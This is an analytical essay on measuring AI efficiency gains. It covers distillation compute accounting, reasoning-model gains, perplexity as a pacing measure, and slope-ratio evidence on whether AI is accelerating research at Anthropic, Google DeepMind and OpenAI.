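Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH themselves and measured a score of 10.03, the lowest among the synthetic datasets they compared and below the 13.77 for filtered web text. They used shorter training runs and a different test format, which may not suit models that learned to reason before answering. The disagreement shows that a dataset's measured value depends heavily on the test.

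Researchers also worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose rare knowledge and variety. Kang and colleagues found no sign of it with rephrased text, but they did find the expected pattern with mixtures containing synthetic textbooks. Their experiments cover only one round of training on generated text, whereas the theory mainly concerns repeated rounds. The advantage of synthetic mixtures also seemed smaller for larger models, which is another reason not to apply gains from small experiments directly to frontier models.

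### Tasks that developers build for training

Some skills hardly appear in existing text, so neither filtering nor rewriting can supply them. Developers create training tasks for these skills instead. They identify something valuable that the model does badly, then either pay experts to demonstrate it or build a software environment where the model can practise it. They check the model's attempts with a program or a set of grading rules, and training reinforces the successful ones.

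Millidge mentions exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A web page may not show the steps between a problem and its solution, so a few thousand such demonstrations can teach a skill missing from billions of ordinary tokens. The gains on the chosen tasks can be very large, but they are weaker evidence about general efficiency.

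### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas in ordinary training a model learns only from the word that came next in the text. If the text says "sofa", the student also learns that "couch" was nearly as likely. It learns more from each word, so it may need far less training text. Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

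Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the cost, which in simplified form is:

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's tokens, and to train the teacher.

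Suppose a teacher model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, while its student has 5 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Suppose also that training a model as good as the student without a teacher would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| What the analyst counts | Compute (FLOP) | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²² | 10× |
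| Training the student and running the teacher | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3× |
| Training the student and the teacher | 6.06 × 10²⁴ | 0.1× |
| All three | 6.46 × 10²⁴ | 0.09× |

The same student model looks ten times as efficient as an ordinary model or less than a tenth as efficient, depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Most databases of training compute record only the student's own training, so distillation shows up in them as software progress.

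DistilBERT, an early and small distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. The apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT's training required. Together, the two training runs used 103% of BERT's compute.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation saves compute. If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation is better up to an amount of compute that rises with the size of the student, after which ordinary training catches up. A teacher that is too much more capable than the student can make the student worse, because the student can't imitate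 it well.

Which row of the table to use depends on the question. A company that can buy answers from someone else's model pays only for those answers and its own training run, so an estimate of what it costs to catch up can leave out the cost of training the teacher model. When estimating the compute needed to reach a capability that no model yet has, there is no teacher whose training could be left out.

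Distillation is unlikely to explain all the fast estimates of software progress. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, estimated 6× a year after trying to exclude them. But the exclusions may be incomplete, because developers often don't disclose whose outputs they trained on, and web text now includes text written by models.

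### Why distillation helps followers more than leaders

If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation might let another developer match the resulting model with 10²⁴ FLOP. But a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not necessarily match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without distillation, because the student mainly learns capabilities the teacher already has. Epoch AI notes that this makes effective compute a misleading measure for distilled models.

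The limit has exceptions. In some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students outperformed weaker teachers. A leading developer can also run its best model for longer on each problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. It can also distil an expensive internal model into one cheap enough to release. Ho thinks OpenAI may have made its reasoning model o3 partly by distilling GPT-4.5. But in each case the developer has to use compute to produce something better than the existing data, whereas a follower largely avoids this.

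Competition between American and Chinese developers shows the difference. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. Matching a frontier model takes far more examples. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

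Some Chinese developers see limits to distillation. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap with the leader but would make it hard to overtake them.

Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic's new defences could provide a test, since the company says they have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But the United States has also tightened Chinese companies'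 access to rented chips, so a wider gap would not show how much of their earlier progress came from distillation.

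## Post-training and reasoning models

Anson Ho's guess that efficiency improves about 10× a year includes post-training. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho says that no existing estimate fully captures post-training's contribution, because there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Scher's catch-up estimates at MIRI include its effects but don't separate them out. The omission has become more serious since 2024, when capability growth sped up around the time Epoch AI says developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

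### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its reasoning. The program marks the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning in the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning in advance. Developers use the same method in the practice environments they build for particular skills.

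Models trained this way write long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1, as a preview in September 2024. A reasoning model can also do better on a hard problem by writing more, which takes more compute for each answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer and 4 × 10¹⁵ to write a 20,000-token one.

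### Why the usual formulas have no place for it

The scaling law behind most efficiency estimates predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D. Reinforcement learning changes neither, and it does little to improve the prediction of ordinary text, so estimates based on prediction error miss the capability gain it produces. Estimates based on benchmark scores include the gain but count nearly all of it as software progress, because the recorded training compute hardly changes.

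An operation used in post-training can improve a model much more than one used in pre-training, so adding the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total doesn't solve the problem. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI judges that, with the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

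If post-training is 1% of total training compute, tripling it raises the total by 2%. An analyst who sees the model improve as if its total compute had tripled will then infer a 2.9× gain in efficiency. If post-training is already half of the total, tripling it doubles the total, and the analyst will infer a gain of only 1.5× from the same improvement. The measured rate of software progress can therefore fall by half even if the methods are just as useful as before.

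Training totals exclude the compute used to answer questions, which can easily exceed the compute used for training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes 2 × N per token, so the two amounts are equal once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 60 billion answers of 500 tokens, or 1.5 billion of 20,000.

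### How much reasoning was worth

Researchers had measured the gains from post-training before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompting and teaching a model to use software tools. They found that a single technique often improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more training compute, though many of the techniques helped only with a narrow range of tasks.

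Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the same idea to reasoning in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built from.

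On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9×. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of competition maths problems and also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, centred around 10×. They think the gain from reasoning models is plausibly bigger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests, and that the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

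The models also used far more compute to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its extended thinking mode, which multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. On a log scale, each would contribute about 3× of a 10× total. Measured by training compute alone, the whole 10× required little extra compute, but that measure leaves out the additional tokens that users pay for.

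The curve probably makes the estimate too low. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so some of the improvement along the curve came from methods. An ordinary model would therefore need more extra compute to catch up than the estimate based on the curve.

The gain also varies with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on one of the maths tests as on GPQA Diamond when it used its longest thinking budget. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with working out where a photograph was taken. Most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. But benchmarks tend to consist of questions with definite answers, which reinforcement learning is good at, so the average gain for real work may be lower.

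Trends on the ECI give another rough estimate of the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI reports that after o1's release, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. At the Rosetta Stone paper's average of about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the extra 8 points are equivalent to increasing compute 7× to 8× a year. This probably overstates the effect, because developers who had moved their best researchers to reasoning models were putting less effort into improving other models.

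### GPT-5 in a standard decomposition

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation of GPT. If it had done so again, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is consistent with its separate estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, it used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the gain in capability from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 at about 0.6 units on the Rosetta Stone scale, which is a normal year's progress at the frontier.

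With the paper's average value of k, 0.168, the decomposition goes as follows:

growth of effective compute = exp(0.6 / 0.168) ≈ 36×

growth of physical compute = 10²⁶ / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1/3.8

efficiency gain = 36 × 3.8 ≈ 135×

In log shares, software contributed 137% of the progress and compute contributed −37%. The efficiency gain would be about 40× with the low figure for GPT-4.5's compute and about 200× with the high figure. Even a 40× gain would be implausibly fast if it all came from five months of new ideas.

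OpenAI already had reasoning models when it released GPT-4.5, which is not one of them, so the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 includes a switch to reasoning that was already possible. With Ho and Berg's figure of 10× for reasoning, the switch accounts for 47% of the log gain and leaves about 13× for everything else. Comparing GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's model from April 2025, avoids this problem because both are reasoning models. GPT-5 scores only about 3 ECI points higher than o3, a gain of roughly 2× if the two took equal compute to train.

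Counting post-training separately shows where a saving came from. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With new post-training methods, the developer can reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. All of the saving comes from post-training, a small part of the budget that has become much more productive, while pre-training is no more efficient than before. A decomposition that uses only the total would record a ninefold gain in efficiency without showing which stage produced it.

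Compute's contribution changes from negative to positive when experiments are counted. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final training runs, was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Post-training methods require extensive testing, so OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. However, the value of k comes from final training runs, so putting the larger total into the same formula would not give a valid new share.

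Counting the compute used to generate answers would further reduce the share of progress credited to software. If GPT-5 had a quarter as many active parameters as GPT-4.5 but generated 20 times as many tokens per answer, it would use five times as much compute per answer. These numbers are an example, since OpenAI has not published either model's size.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run mostly to time constraints. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a large model, because the model has to generate all the attempts, and OpenAI lacked the data and experimental compute to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

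### How long post-training can grow cheaply

Developers can scale up post-training without a much larger budget only while it uses a small share of training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training after that would require a large increase in the total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to last little more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

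It is still unclear how much capability each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds, which matters more for forecasts than the gain from the first reasoning models. Forecasters can't infer this from the early gains, because those gains combine the introduction of a new method with the part of its scaling that took the least compute. Epoch AI expected high returns for at least another year, but warned that a shortage of good training environments could limit them.

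### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of progress designed to exclude post-training. It is based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the prediction error, or loss, used in scaling laws. A log-perplexity of 0.9 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

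In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's underlying abilities and later methods mostly draw them out. The essay reports that the models' loss on OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, but this loss measure has stayed useful since GPT-2. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models.

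Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below come from accounts of that comparison in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and on the Chinese news site ifeng. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so their losses can't be compared.

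| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

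OpenAI's score rose by 49 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. The step from GPT-4o to o3 accounts for 45% of that rise but only about 1% of the fall in loss. A decomposition that measured progress by loss would leave out nearly all of this step, including the reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning. It would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

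Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, a weakness that the loss figures partly address. Equal losses suggest that pre-training contributed little to the differences in score, though they don't prove that o1 was built from GPT-4o, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of its predecessor. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the score gains are equivalent to increasing compute about 50× for o1 and 7× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 50× gain from reasoning would account for about 80% of the apparent efficiency gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

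Post-training may not deserve all the credit for a gain, even when the models being compared have equal losses. Pachocki says that GPT-4 was good enough at using chains of thought to make reinforcement learning on them worthwhile. If the same training would have done little for GPT-3.5, part of o1's gain required both the stronger base model and the new method. How to divide that part between pre-training and post-training is a matter of convention, as it is with methods that save more compute at larger scale. A loss-based decomposition attributes everything it measures to pre-training, while a comparison of o1 with GPT-4o attributes the whole joint part to post-training.

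Kaplan considers total training compute an even worse guide to capability than loss. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Those models therefore used at most about three times Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Fable 5.2 is one of them, extra training compute explains roughly 4 of the 39 points between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the 10²⁶ limit applies only to single training runs, and Kaplan says Anthropic still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

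Loss has technical problems too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the new tokeniser may hide some progress in pre-training. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid this.

The lowest loss a model could reach is also unknown. The fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.876 for GPT-4.5 removed 3% of the avoidable error if the minimum is zero, but 9% if it is 0.6. The same fall in loss should therefore count as more progress the closer a model is to the minimum.

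Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to distort the measure, even if developers don't intend to cheat. Some technical choices, such as how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, can raise a model's loss with almost no harm to the finished product. A cap on pre-training alone would also encourage developers to use smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and loss doesn't measure the progress that comes from reinforcement learning.

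The two measures also differ on when progress was fast. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply. According to ifeng, the evaluator METR found that the loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that the ECI has not accelerated as much. OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

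## Looking for AI self-improvement in capability trends

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, model capabilities should be rising faster than before. Developers now test for this by plotting a capability index against time and fitting one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means capability is growing twice as fast as before. If growth has sped up, the developer has to work out why, which is much harder than detecting the change.

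### How reliable the test is

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and Denain's team tried the test on simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily and then, from a known date, rose twice as fast. They generated noisy benchmark scores for these models, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates, placing the bend where the line fit best. With moderate noise, the test detected the acceleration within two to three months.

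Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When the scores were eight times noisier, detection took about four times as long on average. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company automated its research before the others.

False alarms are a bigger weakness. When the simulated growth rate never changed, the test still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If growth really doubled in 20 out of 100 periods and the test caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. The team recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

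On real data, the team found that frontier capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) to 0.689 units (about 17 points). The slope ratio of 1.95× is just below the 2× threshold the team had chosen. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when their doubling time fell from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75×.

The team attributes the fast progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, but the bend in the trend comes about five months before OpenAI released o1. The fitting method may explain the gap, because if the two fitted lines have to meet, the best fit to a sudden jump starts climbing before the jump happens. If reasoning models were the cause, a new training method nearly doubled the growth rate without needing AI to do the research.

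### Why a bend cannot identify its cause

The slope of a capability index is the sum of the contributions from everything that improves the models. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that the frontier rises by about 13 ECI points a year, with roughly 6 from compute and 7 from software. The table starts from those figures and adds three hypothetical scenarios.

| Points per year from | Before | New human method | AI does research | AI offsets a slowdown |
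|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Human research | 7 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| AI research | 0 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Slope ratio | | 2.0× | 2.0× | 1.0× |

In this example, a new method found by people would produce the same bend as AI research, so readers can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. In the last column, AI research accounts for almost half of the growth, but the line stays straight because compute grows more slowly and people find fewer improvements. Anthropic treats the test mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, because if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. That reasoning holds only if the other drivers haven't weakened over the same period.

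Compute is the easiest cause to check. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 9 points to the index. If compute started growing 10× a year instead of 4.5×, the index would rise by an extra 3 points a year, a slope ratio of only 1.24×. To reach 1.9× through compute alone, training compute would have to grow about 90× a year. But moving compute into post-training can have a much larger effect for a while, because post-training starts from a small share of the total.

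### Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress. The acceleration has to come from AI itself, not from hiring or more compute. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview introduced slope ratios as one way to judge whether a model had reached this threshold.

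Anthropic used AECI scores that it had fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept only the models that had raised the company's best score, each at its highest-scoring setting. It then placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, which gave slope ratios between 1.86× and 4.3×.

The range is wide because a single high score has more effect when the later line is short. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months, its index has been rising by exactly 1 point a month, and its newest model scores 4 points above that trend.

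| Break placed at | Expected gain since then | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous model, 2 months ago | 2 | 6 | 3.0× |
| The model 4 months ago | 4 | 8 | 2.0× |
| The model 6 months ago | 6 | 10 | 1.7× |

The surplus is 4 points in every row. A ratio measured over a few months therefore mostly reflects one model, and Mythos Preview's score was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of error. It concluded that its progress had sped up in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, but didn't know whether the speedup would continue.

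Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct is that Anthropic could identify the advances behind the gain, and the people who made them said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic could not publish the details, but it gave some to outside reviewers.

Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models. That is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but the earlier models may still have contributed to it. Anthropic calculated that the productivity gains its staff reported from Mythos Preview were far too small to double overall progress. Earlier models were weaker, so the same argument should apply to them even more strongly.

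The last reason came from Anthropic's checks of claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

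Together, these reasons make a fairly good case that human research caused the bend, but the best of them depends on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### From 1.5× to 1.9× in the later reports

Anthropic's later estimates moved towards the threshold. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97×. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 then put the acceleration at 1.5× or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 at about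 1.7×.

In November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks spent examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares AECI growth since October 2025 with growth before that date and finds a slope ratio of 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. The figure is higher than in the Haiku card because METR added newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

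The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the growth rate before or after it, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule that out.

The scores Kaplan disclosed in December allow a rough check of the ratio, but the result is sensitive to the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025, a rate of about 16 points a year. At that rate, the score would have reached about 151 by October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November 2026, so the rate since October 2025 would be about 26 points a year, or 1.7× the earlier one. But if the baseline starts with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 132.9, the earlier rate is about 23 points a year and the bend disappears.

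METR's baseline uses more models than this and is steadier, but its estimate still ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× across alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate was 1.4× when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for this lower figure is that Anthropic's data understate its earlier progress. If the recent rate is correct, a baseline about a third higher would lower the estimate from 1.9× to 1.4×. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

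Chan and Huamani describe a further limitation of the index in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. If a developer put more effort into reinforcement learning, which suits the same kind of task, the index would bend upward more than general usefulness did.

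### How much of Anthropic's bend METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this is partly because METR doesn't think hiring, new data or a research breakthrough can explain why the acceleration has lasted, though they may have started it.

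The 2024 acceleration is a reason for caution about this argument. Reasoning models kept progress fast for at least a year because developers could keep scaling up the new method, so an acceleration can last that long without AI doing the research. METR may have better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

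The timing suggests that the cause changed over time. Anthropic's staff first had wide access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, more than four months after the date METR uses for the break. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account in April. The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends mostly on the models trained since then, including the unreleased ones.

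If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a doubling of the growth rate means that AI alone has raised it 1.8×. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were nearer 1.3× or 3×, which would put AI's part at 1.24× or 2.6× if its share were the same. The 1.8× estimate is just below the doubling that Anthropic's policy gives as an example, but that doubling is well within the range of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold.

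Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Google DeepMind's index and its chief's statement

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own research. A heading in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google DeepMind drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an internal index built from 92 tests, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*).

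The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

The difference of 0.027 points a month is not statistically significant, but the true difference could still be large. If Google DeepMind used the usual 5% level, the 95% confidence interval must include zero. If the interval is also symmetric, it extends to at least 0.054, which would put the recent rate at 0.145 points a month, or 1.6× the earlier rate. The data are therefore consistent with no acceleration, but also with an acceleration of 1.6×, which is inside METR's interval for Anthropic.

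Google's executives have described the same period differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said while presenting Argon that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further in an interview published on 29 November, saying that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

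Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report can both be true if he was talking about later models. Brin had said that the company would be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time his remarks were published, and the report could not have measured how those models affected the trend.

They can also both be true of the same models. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may do a large part of the work while the pace stays the same, as in the last column of the table of invented futures. AI may also help the lab release models more often without making capability rise faster, since four small steps a year can add up to the same gain as two large ones.

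But the two accounts conflict if the recent gains Kavukcuoglu describes include Argon's above-trend score. Google DeepMind's report attributes that score to compute and investment, while he would be attributing a large part of it to AI. His statement gives no figure to compare with the index, so it is weak evidence of acceleration. It is still a reason not to treat the October result as final.

### The trend in task length

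In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

Whether this is an acceleration depends on the baseline. The slope ratio is 1.9× against the seven-month doubling time from 2019 to 2025, but only 1.1× against the possible shift to four months that METR had already seen in 2024. Most of the speed-up in task-length growth may therefore date from the arrival of reasoning models, before AI could have done much of the research.

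The time horizons themselves support the same conclusion. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The slope ratio of 1.1× for task length doesn't contradict the 1.9× for Anthropic, which covers one company, uses a different measure, and includes models that outsiders couldn't test. But the lower ratio does mean that the public evidence for a new acceleration since 2025 is weaker than the private evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* argues that the law should require labs to publish indicators of self-improvement. Index scores for unreleased models would be among the most useful indicators, because they would extend the trend to the models most likely to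 show an effect.

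## From faster research tasks to a share of AI progress

Capability trends can show that progress has accelerated but not why. Researchers can also start from how much AI helps with particular research tasks and calculate how much faster capabilities should grow as a result. Completing tasks faster raises the output of research labour, which speeds up software progress and so adds to capability growth. The gain shrinks at each step, so agents that do half of the work five times faster may barely change the overall trend.

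### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more of this evidence than any other developer. It reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour blocks of agent time) for every human workday. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

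These figures measure only how much agents run. OpenAI estimated in November that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents. In the earlier data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which reduced the time saved.

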